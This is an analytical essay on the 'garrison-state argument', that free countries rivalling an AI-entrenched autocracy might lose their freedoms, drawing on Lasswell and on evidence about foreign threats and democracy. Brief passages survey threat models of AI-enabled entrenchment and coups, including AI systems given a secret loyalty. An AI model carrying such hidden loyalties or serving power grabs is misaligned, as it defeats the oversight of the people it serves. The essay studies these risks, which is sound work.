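# The garrison-state argument that free societies erode while competing with an AI autocracy

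## What does the argument claim?

The garrison-state argument is that free countries competing with a powerful autocracy for a very long time would give up much of what made them worth preserving. It assumes a possible future in which one major state has used artificial intelligence (AI) to make its government practically impossible to overthrow, while other countries are still free and no country conquers another. To keep up with their rival, the free countries would take on more and more surveillance, secrecy and central control of AI. The damage would therefore include their lost freedom as well as whatever the autocracy controls. The name comes from the American political scientist Harold Lasswell, who used "garrison state" for a state in which specialists on violence are the most powerful group and social life centres on fighting effectiveness.

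### How a regime could become entrenched

An *entrenched AI autocracy* is one that controls only part of the world and uses AI to make its own overthrow or reform practically impossible. The *free remainder* consists of the countries outside it that are free when the rivalry begins. The argument is about whether those countries are still free a century later.

No dictatorship has managed this kind of permanence so far. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a survey by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, traces the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign enemies, resistance at home, and trouble over who succeeds the dictator. AI could weaken resistance at home in at least two ways.

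One is surveillance. Police states have always needed many people to listen, read and inform. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a system that reads all the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so.

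AI could also let dictators use force without willing soldiers. Dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but armed drones under AI control would not. Strikes could lose their power too. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that rulers could replace striking workers with AI systems. On succession, 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could direct an AI system to keep pursuing the regime's goals after his death.

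80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance of successful entrenchment in the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. But success in this estimate includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. A ruler who only wants to be impossible to remove at home has an easier task, so the figure probably understates the chance of domestic entrenchment, which is the case that matters for this argument.

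Foreign enemies are the only force this scenario leaves in place. It assumes no state gains a *decisive military advantage*, a lead large enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. Amodei describes a similar standoff, which he compares to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have strong AI, none can overpower the others, and each represses its own population. Every bloc in his version is already autocratic, while the garrison-state argument begins earlier, with one autocratic bloc, and is about whether the others would gradually become autocratic too.

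### The four premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The free remainder must compete with the entrenched AI autocracy for its own security.
2. This competition rewards surveillance, secrecy and central control of AI.
3. These practices outlast the need for them, or the need never ends.
4. What they destroy is a large part of what made the free remainder valuable.

The conclusion is that anyone who counts only the autocracy's own share of the future understates the loss.

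The need to compete (premise 1) follows fairly naturally if AI determines military strength. Amodei sees no alternative to arming democracies with AI, because only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, and a country that falls behind may not catch up, since each generation of systems helps build the next. The premise would fail if free countries could be safe without keeping pace. A secure nuclear deterrent might be enough, though Amodei worries that AI could locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. An agreement not to race might also be enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, model the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. If they are right, and if each side can verify that the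 other is complying, rival states could avoid an AI race.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that competition rewards the wrong things. Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing state would have to develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without public input, and that the few people in control of it would then hold the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the state held over foreigners. They assume that superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage, but in the garrison-state scenario nobody gains one. Their reasoning therefore applies better to the years in which governments believe such an advantage is within reach than to a long stalemate. Amodei's version does not depend on this assumption. He thinks AI tools could get around the safeguards that stop democracies' armies and intelligence services from turning on the population, because so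 few people are needed to operate the tools.

Some historical evidence suggests that rivalry has rewarded openness, which counts against premise 2. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews explanations for the spread of democracy and reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Rulers needed mass armies and higher taxes, and they extended the vote to get both. Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, perhaps partly because they choose them more carefully. This record suggests that foreign danger has sometimes made countries freer. Von Knebel doubts that the pattern will survive, since an automated army needs no conscripts and an automated economy needs fewer educated workers. The historical evidence may therefore be a poor guide to a rivalry fought with AI.

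Under premise 3, the erosion of freedom could become permanent in two ways. The agencies, laws and habits that a government creates in an emergency can outlast it, or the emergency itself can continue. The second is where an entrenched autocracy differs from earlier enemies, which free countries could at least hope to outlast. Cases in which a country built up emergency powers and later dismantled them would weaken the case for the first route but not the second, which fails only if the autocracy stops being dangerous or free countries learn to live beside it without emergency measures. The useful quantity is the *recovery rate*, the yearly chance that a country whose freedoms have eroded becomes free again. Von Knebel cites research finding that only about one in five democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoids a complete breakdown, but this figure covers slides from every cause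 and doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry.

The last premise, premise 4, is about how much free societies lose. A country with large intelligence agencies and a secret AI programme may still have contested elections, a critical press and open borders. If most of what people value about free countries survives these changes, premise 4 is false even when the other three are true. It would have stronger support if free societies lost things that other goods depend on, such as the ability to find out what a government is doing and to remove it.

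Even shallow damage to free countries could matter a great deal if it were permanent, by the reasoning in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on what people who care about the long-term future should try to change. The paper describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1% risk of human extinction but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. It concludes that having this government would be worse than accepting the risk.

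### How close a partial autocracy comes to an existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys all or most of humanity's long-term potential. The wording derives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who included the "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential for desirable development alongside extinction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls one variety an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a form with little or no value.

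Writers on the subject usually illustrate this with a regime that rules the whole planet. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, has an oppressive regime take permanent control of the entire world. A regime that holds a quarter or a third of it is a harder case, and the answer depends on how much potential an event must remove before it qualifies. One family of definitions that Greaves develops makes the threshold explicit. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

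$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha \,\big(E[V] - E_X[V]\big)$$

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E with subscript C is its expected value if the event happens, and E with subscript X is its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss from the event must be compared with the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says 50% would also be reasonable.

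Suppose, for illustration, that the autocracy holds 30% of the future's value and ruins all of it. If the free remainder is unharmed, the total loss is 30%, which is below both the 50% and 90% thresholds for an existential catastrophe. The total would pass 50% if the free remainder lost about 29% of its own value, and 90% if it lost about 86%. Moderate damage in the free countries could therefore make a partial autocracy an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold, but under the 90% threshold those countries would have to become nearly as bad as their rival.

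The damage could happen gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a different danger, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over their roles, and argues that even a slow loss is an existential catastrophe if it is irrecoverable. Whether the damage counts as an existential catastrophe may also matter less than it seems. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains an argument that groups with very different values could divide the future's resources, so that the future's total value could fall anywhere between nearly nothing and the best possible. A permanent loss of 45% would fall short of both of Greaves's thresholds but would still be enormous.

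### Erosion, conquest and coup

*Erosion* is a lasting loss of political freedom, open information or divided power inside a free country. Wartime measures that the country later drops don't count. Free countries could also lose their freedom in ways unrelated to the garrison-state argument, which are easy to confuse with the erosion it describes.

Conquest is the easiest threat to distinguish from the erosion the argument describes. If the autocracy gains a decisive military advantage and uses it, the remaining free societies disappear, and how competition would have changed them no longer matters.

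A coup at home is harder to classify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could let a small group take power. That group could be foreign enemies who hack the machines, people at the companies that build them, or leaders already in office. Forethought adds that someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty. Much of this could happen without a foreign rival. A rough test is whether the country would have lost its freedom even if the autocracy had never existed. If so, the loss belongs to a different argument.

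The test does not always give a clear answer. Katzke and Futerman expect a successful superintelligence project to make a coup far more likely, because it would put so much power in so few hands. If a government launched the project only because it feared a rival, rivalry is part of the cause, and it seems fair to count the extra risk toward the garrison-state argument, but not the risk that existed anyway.

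Erosion can proceed through statutes, budgets and court rulings, with voters approving many of the steps. There may be no moment when resistance seems obviously called for, as there is when a coup breaks the law or an invasion crosses a border.

### Where the parts come from

No single text seems to make the whole argument. Amodei comes close on the first two premises. He wants democracies armed with AI, but compares those arms to an immune system that can turn on the body. He proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. A Fox News opinion article from April 2026 is the nearest popular version. Its author supports the race with China but fears that systems built to outcompete Beijing could turn inward through thousands of small decisions made for speed. Neither writer argues that the damage in free countries would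 be permanent, or estimates how much harm it would do over the long run.

The writers who do count long-run value have mostly focused on other harms. An 80,000 Hours survey includes a scenario called "One country is lost", which is nearly the starting point of the garrison-state argument, but the harm it describes is the oppression of the people inside that country. The survey also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who puts the chance of a thousand-year world totalitarian government at 5%, falling to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease. The garrison-state argument is compatible with Caplan's view that having many countries is a strong protection, since it concerns what the surviving countries might lose in order to stay independent.

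The claim that foreign danger turns a free society into a militarized one is much older than worries about AI, and it has always had opponents. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* states the opposing view in its title and traces the term "garrison state" to an influential article that Lasswell published in 1941.

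## What did Lasswell mean by a garrison state?

Lasswell published his article on the garrison state in early 1941, while German aircraft were bombing British cities and before the United States entered the war. By then he had written a dissertation on First World War propaganda, undergone psychoanalysis in Berlin and published a book on the psychology of politicians, according to the political scientist Gabriel Almond's *Harold Dwight Lasswell* (1987). This background shows in the article, which covers fear and morale at least as much as armies.

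The specialists on violence in Lasswell's *The Garrison State* are soldiers. He thought businessmen, whom he called specialists on bargaining, had dominated modern societies until then and were losing that position. On the way to military rule, a country might pass through a "party propaganda state", where propagandists dominate, or a "party bureaucratic state", where the party's organisers make the important decisions.

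### A probable future

Lasswell calls the garrison state a *developmental construct*, meaning a disciplined picture of where society may be heading. The idea comes from his earlier work. Almond explains that Lasswell wanted political science to combine equilibrium analysis, the study of stable and recurring patterns, with developmental analysis, the study of how a society turns into something else.

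Lasswell's garrison state is a developmental construct, which is a description of a whole possible future society. A construct draws on individual trends, such as population or industrial output, but it also uses imagination and general knowledge of history rather than just extending each trend by some rule. Lasswell says that a construct is neither a scientific law nor a firm forecast. A rational person would hold several and give each a probability. He gives no probability for the garrison state, and says it may be no more likely than some other futures.

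Lasswell wanted the garrison-state idea to help social scientists decide what to study first. He argued that researchers who value democracy and think a garrison state is probable should quickly study what helps democracy survive, just as anthropologists who expect a traditional society to disappear should collect their data about it soon.

Lasswell's prediction is hard to prove wrong because he called the garrison state only probable, and a country that stays free is consistent with that. But he also explains why soldiers would come to power, and evidence could show that this explanation is wrong.

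### From air raids to military rule

Before Lasswell, Auguste Comte had placed a military state at the start of political history, and Herbert Spencer had divided all societies into military and industrial types. Lasswell asked what a military state would look like with modern technology, and he thought no such state existed yet. The great powers had given their armed forces enormous authority in emergencies, but he did not count these arrangements because they were temporary and people had not accepted them as normal.

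Lasswell's explanation begins with bombers that can reach cities. They endanger civilians as well as soldiers, and in some periods more civilians than soldiers may die. Lasswell calls this the "socialization of danger". It turns the whole nation into "one unified technical enterprise", because factories, transport and public morale matter as much to the war as the troops. The people directing the fighting therefore have to think about nearly every part of social life.

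Military leaders worry particularly about morale, because a modern assembly line is easy to sabotage and people in thousands of specialised jobs develop different outlooks and loyalties. Lasswell concludes that these leaders would have to learn administration, personnel management, public relations and propaganda. As states became more militarised, their soldiers would spend more time on skills associated with civilian life.

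The last step of the argument is the weakest. If modern war requires both military and managerial skill, civilian managers could learn about war and keep control. Lasswell expects the two sets of skills to merge but doesn't really explain why soldiers would end up in charge. He does ask whether "civilianizing" the ruling group would make a garrison state less harsh, so he evidently thought the mix of soldiers and civilians could vary.

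### Life in a garrison state

Lasswell predicts that a garrison state will replace elections with plebiscites. He thinks the public will lose a way to form and express opinions, because plebiscites only produce displays of unanimity. Rival parties will disappear, and so will independent economic, religious and cultural associations, apart from secret societies. If any large assembly survives, it will meet briefly each year to hear ceremonial speeches and ratify decisions the leaders have already made. A supreme authority and his council will make the laws, and citizens who want something will have to petition for it. The rulers will choose their own successors, mostly from the officer corps.

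In a garrison state, everyone has a duty to work, and all work is public work, so anyone who refuses a job is breaking military discipline and must "obey or die". The government abolishes unemployment "psychologically", mostly by redefining words. It sends some people to forced-labour gangs, which frighten everyone else. Lasswell expects most citizens to approve of the gangs. Because they have been trained since childhood to suppress their own urge to disobey, seeing the gangs would disturb them, and they would reassure themselves that the prisoners must be guilty.

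In Lasswell's garrison state, incomes become somewhat more equal, because a government that exposes everyone to bombing also needs everyone to keep fighting and producing. Safety is shared most evenly and power least evenly, with income and respect in between. The rulers can smooth out booms and slumps because business customs no longer stop them, but they hold down the production of consumer goods and favour weapons.

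To keep people willing to go without, the rulers rely on war scares. Scares that never lead to fighting lose their effect, and Lasswell expects that the rulers would then want some actual bloodshed. But they would also have a reason to avoid a real war, which might force them to give up some of their own income to maintain morale. He thinks ambitious junior officers and popular discontent would push the rulers towards fighting, but that many of them would prefer drill and ceremony. A garrison state could therefore stay at peace for long periods.

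In a long rivalry with an entrenched AI autocracy, a government could exaggerate a real danger instead of inventing one. Citizens without access to secret intelligence would find the exaggeration hard to detect.

Some of these features matter more than others. *Lasswell panelists consider integrity of democracies when defense dominates*, a report on a discussion among political scientists, includes Richard Rosecrance's list of the garrison state's characteristics. The first two, rule by specialists on violence and fighting effectiveness as the measure of policy, make up the definition, so a country could lack forced labour and still be a garrison state. Most of the others describe how Lasswell imagined such a state would work in practice, including a prediction that rulers would use drugs to dull the critical faculties of people they held in low esteem.

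### Instrumental and mystic democracy

Lasswell expected the rulers of a garrison state to keep talking about democracy. To explain how, he distinguished *authority*, the power people formally expect someone to have, from *control*, the power that person actually has.

*Instrumental democracy* exists where both authority and control are widely spread among the members of a state. *Mystic "democracy"* can exist where very few people hold both, as long as the rulers regularly speak for the people as a whole. Lasswell puts the word in quotation marks because he does not consider this democracy. Any dictatorship can celebrate its own "democracy" while dismissing majority votes as merely mechanical.

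In an intermediate case that the 1941 article does not name, authority might remain widely spread while control becomes concentrated. The legislature could still have the legal power to decide on war, surveillance and weapons, while a small group of officials made the real decisions. Lasswell's later writing is mostly about this possibility.

### The falling value of unskilled labour

Lasswell predicted that forced labour would fall mainly on unskilled manual workers and suspected opponents of the regime. Machines had reduced the demand for unskilled work, and he wrote that "as the value of labor declines in production, it also declines in warfare", so rulers would treat these workers with less consideration. He made an exception for governments that relied on unskilled workers as fighters, which would have to give them respect and a share in the national enthusiasm.

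Von Knebel uses the same reasoning to explain why European rulers extended the vote around major wars, but Lasswell applies it to people the rulers no longer need. Lasswell's remark is only a few lines long, and he offers little evidence for its military half. It may still be the part of the article that matters most for AI, since automation could take the same kind of leverage away from skilled workers and soldiers too.

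### How the idea changed

Lasswell first wrote about the garrison state in 1937, the year Japan began its full-scale invasion of China, in *Sino-Japanese crisis*, an article subtitled "the garrison state versus the civilian state". He later called it a preliminary discussion. By 1941 he presented the garrison state as a possible future for all the great powers, though Japan still came first when he asked where it might appear.

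Around 1950 Lasswell turned to national security in peacetime. His *National security and individual freedom* (1950) was a research study for the Committee for Economic Development, a group of American business executives. In December 1949 the committee had warned that too much secrecy in defence policy could lead to a "garrison-police state". The socialist writer Mary Bell (1949) quotes the warning at length in *"Welfare State" or Garrison State?* and takes some pleasure in the fact that it came from capitalists.

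In the committee's account, security rules first cut off the public's sources of information, leaving newspapers to print official handouts. Editors and commentators judge events less accurately, and public discussion withers. Political parties decline, and Congress and the courts lose power. Citizens lose influence because they no longer know what the government is doing. The committee was alarmed by the size of security spending, which Bell puts at about $20 billion a year, and by the small number of people who managed it in secret.

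The committee's words describe a different route from the one in Lasswell's 1941 article. In the article, the government takes control because it needs everyone's labour and morale. In the committee's version, secrecy causes most of the harm, and a country could lose much of its freedom without air raids or forced labour. This is closer to the garrison-state argument's premise that competition rewards secrecy. A secret AI programme might need the cooperation of only a small part of the population, so a theory that depends on mass mobilisation would explain little about it.

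The police also became more important in Lasswell's account. In a later essay on the "garrison-prison state", from around 1950, soldiers and police officers begin as advisers to civilian officials and gradually gain standing, even in countries with strong traditions of civilian control. The essay appears in the posthumous collection *Essays on the Garrison State* (1997), which also reprints the articles of 1937 and 1941.

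The other, his 1962 restatement *The Garrison State Hypothesis Today*, describes a movement from the mixed ruling groups of the nineteenth century towards dominance by the military and police. Lasswell still thought the conditions for a garrison state were likely to be met, despite some people's hopes that the destructiveness of nuclear weapons would make countries agree to unite. The main change was in what such a state would look like. *The Garrison State in America* (Fitch, 1985) summarises it as a country that would keep many of the outward forms of democracy while real power became concentrated among military officers and "militarized civilians".

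### Why the later version is harder to refute

Anyone could check the 1941 predictions by asking whether a country still had contested elections, rival parties, a working legislature and independent associations. A country that had all of these after decades of military danger was not the kind of state the article described.

Under the 1962 version, most of this evidence no longer counts, because a garrison state may also have elections and a legislature. The idea of "militarized civilians" makes the problem worse, because if civilians are in charge, a supporter of the theory can reply that they think like soldiers. Without an independent way to identify such people, the theory can fit almost any government with a large defence budget.

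Secrecy also makes Lasswell's idea hard to test. The Graduate Institute's *Garrison State Project*, which the political scientist David Sylvan led from 2015 to 2019, set out to test it in seven democracies over a period of almost 70 years. They included large and small states, alliance members and neutrals, and states with and without colonies. If security agencies had gained power in all seven, the cause would probably not be peculiar to the United States. But the project could not observe the garrison state directly. Specialists on violence often deliberately leave their actions undocumented, many written records are classified, and many officials from earlier periods have died. Budgets are also a poor guide, because governments often hide intelligence spending among other items.

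The project also uses a much weaker definition than Lasswell did in 1941. It counts a developed democracy as a garrison state if its security organisations grow, become more active and face less and less oversight. This could happen in a country where soldiers are far from the most powerful group, and is closer to the erosion described in the garrison-state argument. Evidence that security agencies have grown would therefore be much stronger support for the claim that freedom is eroding than for the claim that soldiers are taking over.

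The later version can still be tested in principle. It would be doubtful if elected leaders regularly overruled the armed forces and intelligence agencies on important questions, and if courts and legislatures could uncover secret programmes and close them. These tests depend on who wins when institutions disagree, which is harder to find out than whether a country holds elections.

### Fitch's test

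Fitch looked for a part of the theory that leaves a public record, and chose to study how much violence Americans expected. He assumed that a garrison state is unlikely to develop where people expect peace. His main evidence was the State of the Union message, the president's report to Congress, which is usually annual. He studied the messages since 1946 using content analysis, a method of systematically classifying and counting what texts contain, and also used public opinion data. Almond credits Lasswell himself with inventing content analysis.

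The messages are a useful source because they are public and let a researcher compare presidents on the same kind of occasion over four decades. But presidents use these speeches to persuade, so a speech that dwells on danger might show that a president expected war, or that he wanted Congress to approve a larger budget. The second possibility would resemble the war scares in Lasswell's article. Opinion data can help by showing whether the public was worried too.

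A garrison state may require people to expect violence, but that expectation is not enough to create one. Low expectations of violence would be evidence against the theory, since rulers would have trouble justifying sacrifice and obedience. High expectations would be much weaker evidence for it, because a frightened country can still keep its soldiers and police under control. Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* argues that distrust of government power stopped Cold War fears from producing a garrison state in the United States.

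High expectations may not be necessary. They would be if power shifted through mass mobilisation, which requires the public to accept sacrifices, but a government that relied on secrecy could keep the public calm while a few officials gained control. Fitch's measure therefore suits the 1941 route better than the one the Committee for Economic Development feared.

### What Lasswell did not claim

Lasswell thought a garrison state would have some tendency to return to discipline if it began to relax, though he did not say it would last forever. His reason was psychoanalytic: people raised to value sacrifice would feel guilty about enjoying themselves and go back to their old habits. He presents no data for this, and it is a weak basis for expecting a very low recovery rate. If friends of democracy could not prevent a garrison state, he wanted them to preserve as many democratic values as possible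 within it. He saw the wider sharing of respect among most citizens as one point in its favour.

Lasswell thought the danger extended beyond dictatorships. He suggested that garrison states would appear in Japan, Germany, Russia and the United States, in that order, though he ended the list with a question mark. He left open whether the change would require a violent revolution, and whether it would produce several huge garrison states or a single world state under one of them.

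He also did not argue that one garrison state must produce others. In the 1941 article, the main pressure comes from modern weapons, which endanger every great power. Several countries could therefore become garrison states for the same reason, without reacting to each other's form of government. Later readers have sometimes put more weight on the enemy. In *Lecture 2*, course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Petersen (2003) treats international threat as the key cause. But the threat need not come from a garrison state, since bombers from a democracy would endanger civilians just as much.

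The garrison-state argument about AI makes a stronger claim, that an autocracy can damage free countries just by remaining a dangerous rival. Lasswell's article makes this easier to imagine but provides no evidence that foreign rivals have had this effect on democracies.

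## Does a foreign threat make democracies less free?

A dangerous rival could make a free country less free in at least three ways. In *adaptation*, the government gathers power to meet the danger. In *selection*, countries with less effective institutions lose to stronger rivals or copy them. In *consent*, frightened citizens accept limits they would normally refuse.

### Adaptation

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in the early twentieth century that a country's constitution depends heavily on its military position. The sea protected Britain, so it could manage with a small army and kept a strong parliament. Prussia had open land borders and built a large standing army, with an absolute monarchy and a bureaucracy to supply it. The American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war", put more weight on money. Rulers who wanted to fight had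 to extract taxes, men and supplies, and the offices they created to do this grew into the modern state.

A state can grow stronger without becoming less free. Desch, in *War and strong states, peace and weak states*, concludes that the two world wars and the Cold War increased the scope of states, but the same decades brought universal suffrage to Western Europe. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* describes the usual explanation for wartime state-building as a kind of contract, in which rulers and social groups pool resources for their common defence. People who have something the ruler needs can ask for something in return, and von Knebel explains wartime extensions of the vote in the same way. So if governments adapt to foreign threats, we should expect them to grow, but the effect on freedom depends on how much they need their citizens' cooperation.

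Foreign competition does not always make the state grow. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* concludes that competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to govern directly, and that it can also produce large, decentralised empires. The article also questions Tilly's mechanism, arguing that leaders try to maximise their resources whether or not they face foreign competition. If that is right, a government may cite a rival to justify powers it would have wanted anyway.

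*Danger all Along* (Åsblad 2022) uses data on the world's autocracies from 1960 to 2009 and finds that dictators respond to a neighbour's military build-up by strengthening the state only if they share power with other members of the elite, because such dictators worry less about being overthrown from within. The study covers no democracies, but it is a reason not to assume that foreign danger affects every government in the same way.

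### Selection

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, argues that competition selects for societies that adopt useful technologies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that technology itself doesn't force anyone to use it, but military and economic competition does. A society can ignore a useful technology until a rival gains an advantage by adopting it. The society must then adopt it too or risk losing its resources to that rival.

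His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the government brought gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had largely lost the skill. This lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan could choose its own way of life only while stronger countries left it alone, and the sea had helped keep them away.

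Most cases are less clear, because states rarely wait to be attacked before they reform. Dafoe borrows the idea of *vicarious selection* from the history of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they can find its flaws without crashing a plane. Governments can likewise imagine losing a war and reform in advance. Competition can therefore change a country that nobody attacks, but this makes selection hard to observe. A historian who studies any one decision will find officials with beliefs and ambitions, and may reasonably conclude that those caused it.

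In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this reasoning to the internal structure of states, examining how competitive pressure and technology together shape it. "Anarchy" has its usual meaning in international relations, the absence of any government above states. If selection works this way, a country whose citizens and elected leaders prefer open government might still have to choose between its institutions and its security.

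But competition between countries favours whatever works, and for much of the past two centuries that has included considerable freedom. Von Knebel cites an estimate that democratisation raises income per person by about 20%, although researchers disagree about whether democracies are also more innovative. Pressure to keep up with rich, well-armed democracies would push other countries towards freedom.

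Selection also acts on some institutions more than others. Dafoe mentions Britain's early electricity system, a patchwork of local networks that the historian Thomas Hughes thought well suited to British ideas of democracy. The patchwork became too expensive under the pressure of war, and the country moved to a national grid. Britain lost some local control but remained a democracy. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years, finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more competitors. That supports the claim that rivalry spreads technology, but it doesn't show whether political institutions change too.

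Institutions can spread for reasons other than military strength. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, explains why sovereign territorial states replaced other kinds of political organisation in Europe. These states had an advantage in war, partly because they rationalised their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures. They also gained from recognising one another as sovereign. A group of free countries that traded and shared technology mainly with each other might similarly reward openness among its members, even while competition with an outside rival rewarded secrecy.

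In the garrison-state argument, selection among competing countries threatens free societies only if surveillance, secrecy and central control make a country stronger in a contest over AI. Selection works against those practices if they make it weaker.

### Consent

The best-known evidence on consent comes from a national survey conducted in the United States shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) used it to examine whether people would give up particular liberties for greater safety. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. People who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberties for safety.

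Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), a press release about the same research, reports that a majority of Americans would not give up civil liberties for more security, even though 84% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack. This is compatible with fear lowering support for civil liberties, since support can fall and still stay above half.

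A single survey also cannot show that fear came first, because people who already favour strong authority may be quicker to feel threatened. Davis and Silver later ran a national panel from 2001 to 2004, interviewing the same people in three waves to track changes in their views. Davis's later book, *Negative Liberty*, challenges the common belief that fear made Americans acquiesce. One reason to doubt that belief is that confidence in the government did not last. Davis reports that 66% of Americans were confident in September 2001 that the government could prevent further attacks, but many came to see its policies as less effective over time.

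This kind of consent looks too weak and too short-lived to explain a century of erosion. People get used to a danger, or stop believing that the measures against it work. The importance of trust in government also fits Friedberg's view that distrust protected Americans during the Cold War.

Governments may not need much consent, however, because the public can hardly object to measures it has not heard of. Davis notes that many of the new police powers after 2001 came from executive orders or from rule changes that officials quietly announced in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. Congress approved only some of the restrictions, in the USA Patriot Act.

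### What the cross-national studies can show

Threatened countries are less democratic on average, but any comparison between countries faces a problem of reverse causation, because dictatorships may also provoke more threats. Political scientists have mostly met this problem while studying the *democratic peace*, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. If peace produces democracy, rather than the other way round, then democracy explains less of that peace than it seems to, and foreign threats make countries less free.

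Thompson (1996), in *Democracy and peace*, argues that peace often came before democracy. Many of the states that became the first liberal republics and democracies had already stopped having to fight over who would dominate their region, and Thompson argues that this made it easier for them to become democratic and stay that way. Looking at the order of events addresses reverse causation, which a simple correlation does not, but something else could have produced both peace and democracy. For example, being an island or remote might have made both easier to achieve.

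Gibler's *The Territorial Peace* focuses on threats to a country's land. When a neighbour threatens to take territory, opposition politicians join the leader in defending the country, and the leader can use their support to make greater executive power permanent. This combines adaptation with something close to consent from rival politicians, who would normally be the first to object. Settled borders reduce the need for armies and centralised government on both sides, which according to Gibler helps explain why democracies tend to appear next to each other.

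Gibler's statistical tests mostly start from the democratic peace. Among countries that share a border, the apparent effect of joint democracy on peace disappears once the analysis accounts for territorial threat. In later work on whole regions, Gibler finds that joint democracy makes conflict less likely only after the region has settled its borders, and even then the decrease is almost imperceptible. This order again suggests that peace comes before democracy. However, evidence that democracy does little to cause peace doesn't measure how much freedom a threatened country loses. Democracies might also be better at settling their borders, in which case some of the causation would run from democracy to peace.

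The most direct test of what happens before a war counts against the garrison-state argument. If preparing for war makes countries less free, their institutions should become more autocratic in the years before the fighting starts. *A Test for Reverse Causality in the Democratic Peace Relationship* examines wars between 1816 and 1992 that involved neighbours or major powers, using interrupted time-series analysis to compare each country's institutions over time. It finds that countries were about as likely to become more democratic as more autocratic.

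This result is useful because it compares countries with their own past, so it doesn't confuse the effect of a threat with long-standing differences between, say, Sweden and Russia. But it covers only the lead-up to wars that happened, so it leaves out the kind of rivalry the garrison-state argument describes, which lasts for decades without a war. Measures of formal institutions can also miss the growth of a secret police force or the harassment of a minority.

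*Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry* studies a more relevant kind of threat, *strategic rivalry*, in which states regard each other as lasting threats even when they are not fighting. The article proposes that an outside enemy unites a regime's supporters but not its opponents, contrary to the usual expectation that it unites the country. It also proposes that rivalry inflames domestic unrest. Unrest would give a government a new reason for repression, since protest looks more dangerous when an enemy might exploit it. It could also make an unpopular regime easier to remove.

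Given these studies, it is fairly likely that threats to a country's territory make it harder for that country to become democratic. The studies provide much weaker evidence that a dangerous rival causes an established democracy to lose its freedom. The garrison-state argument depends on the second claim, because it is about countries that are already free.

### Five countries on the front line

Another way to test the argument is to look at countries that lived beside hostile powers for decades. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate political institutions and combines their ratings into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1. The scores below are rounded because small differences between expert ratings mean little.

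| Country | Main threat | Main restrictions | Liberal democracy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | North Korea, which invaded in 1950 | National Security Act from 1948; military rule after the 1961 coup; authoritarian constitution of 1972; martial law in 1980 | Below about 0.25 in the early 1980s; roughly 0.6 to 0.8 since the 2000s |
| Taiwan | China, which claims the island | Martial law from 1949 to 1987; emergency constitutional provisions from 1948 to 1991 | Below about 0.2 in the early 1980s; roughly 0.7 in recent years |
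| West Germany | Soviet and East German forces | Communist Party ban in 1956; emergency laws in 1968; screening of public employees from 1972 | Around 0.8 by the 1980s |
| Finland | The Soviet Union, which invaded in 1939 | Self-censorship about Moscow; presidential term extended without an election in 1973 | Around 0.8 by the 1980s |
| Israel | Neighbouring Arab states, armed groups and later Iran | State of emergency since 1948; military government over Arab citizens until 1966 | Roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for most of recent decades |

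South Korea and Taiwan are the hardest cases for the garrison-state argument. Rulers in both used a real enemy to justify dictatorship. South Korea's National Security Act made it a crime to praise or help the North, and governments used it against students, trade unionists and opposition politicians. The Nationalist government on Taiwan imprisoned and executed people as communist agents. It also kept legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s in office for decades, arguing that new elections had to wait until it recovered the mainland.

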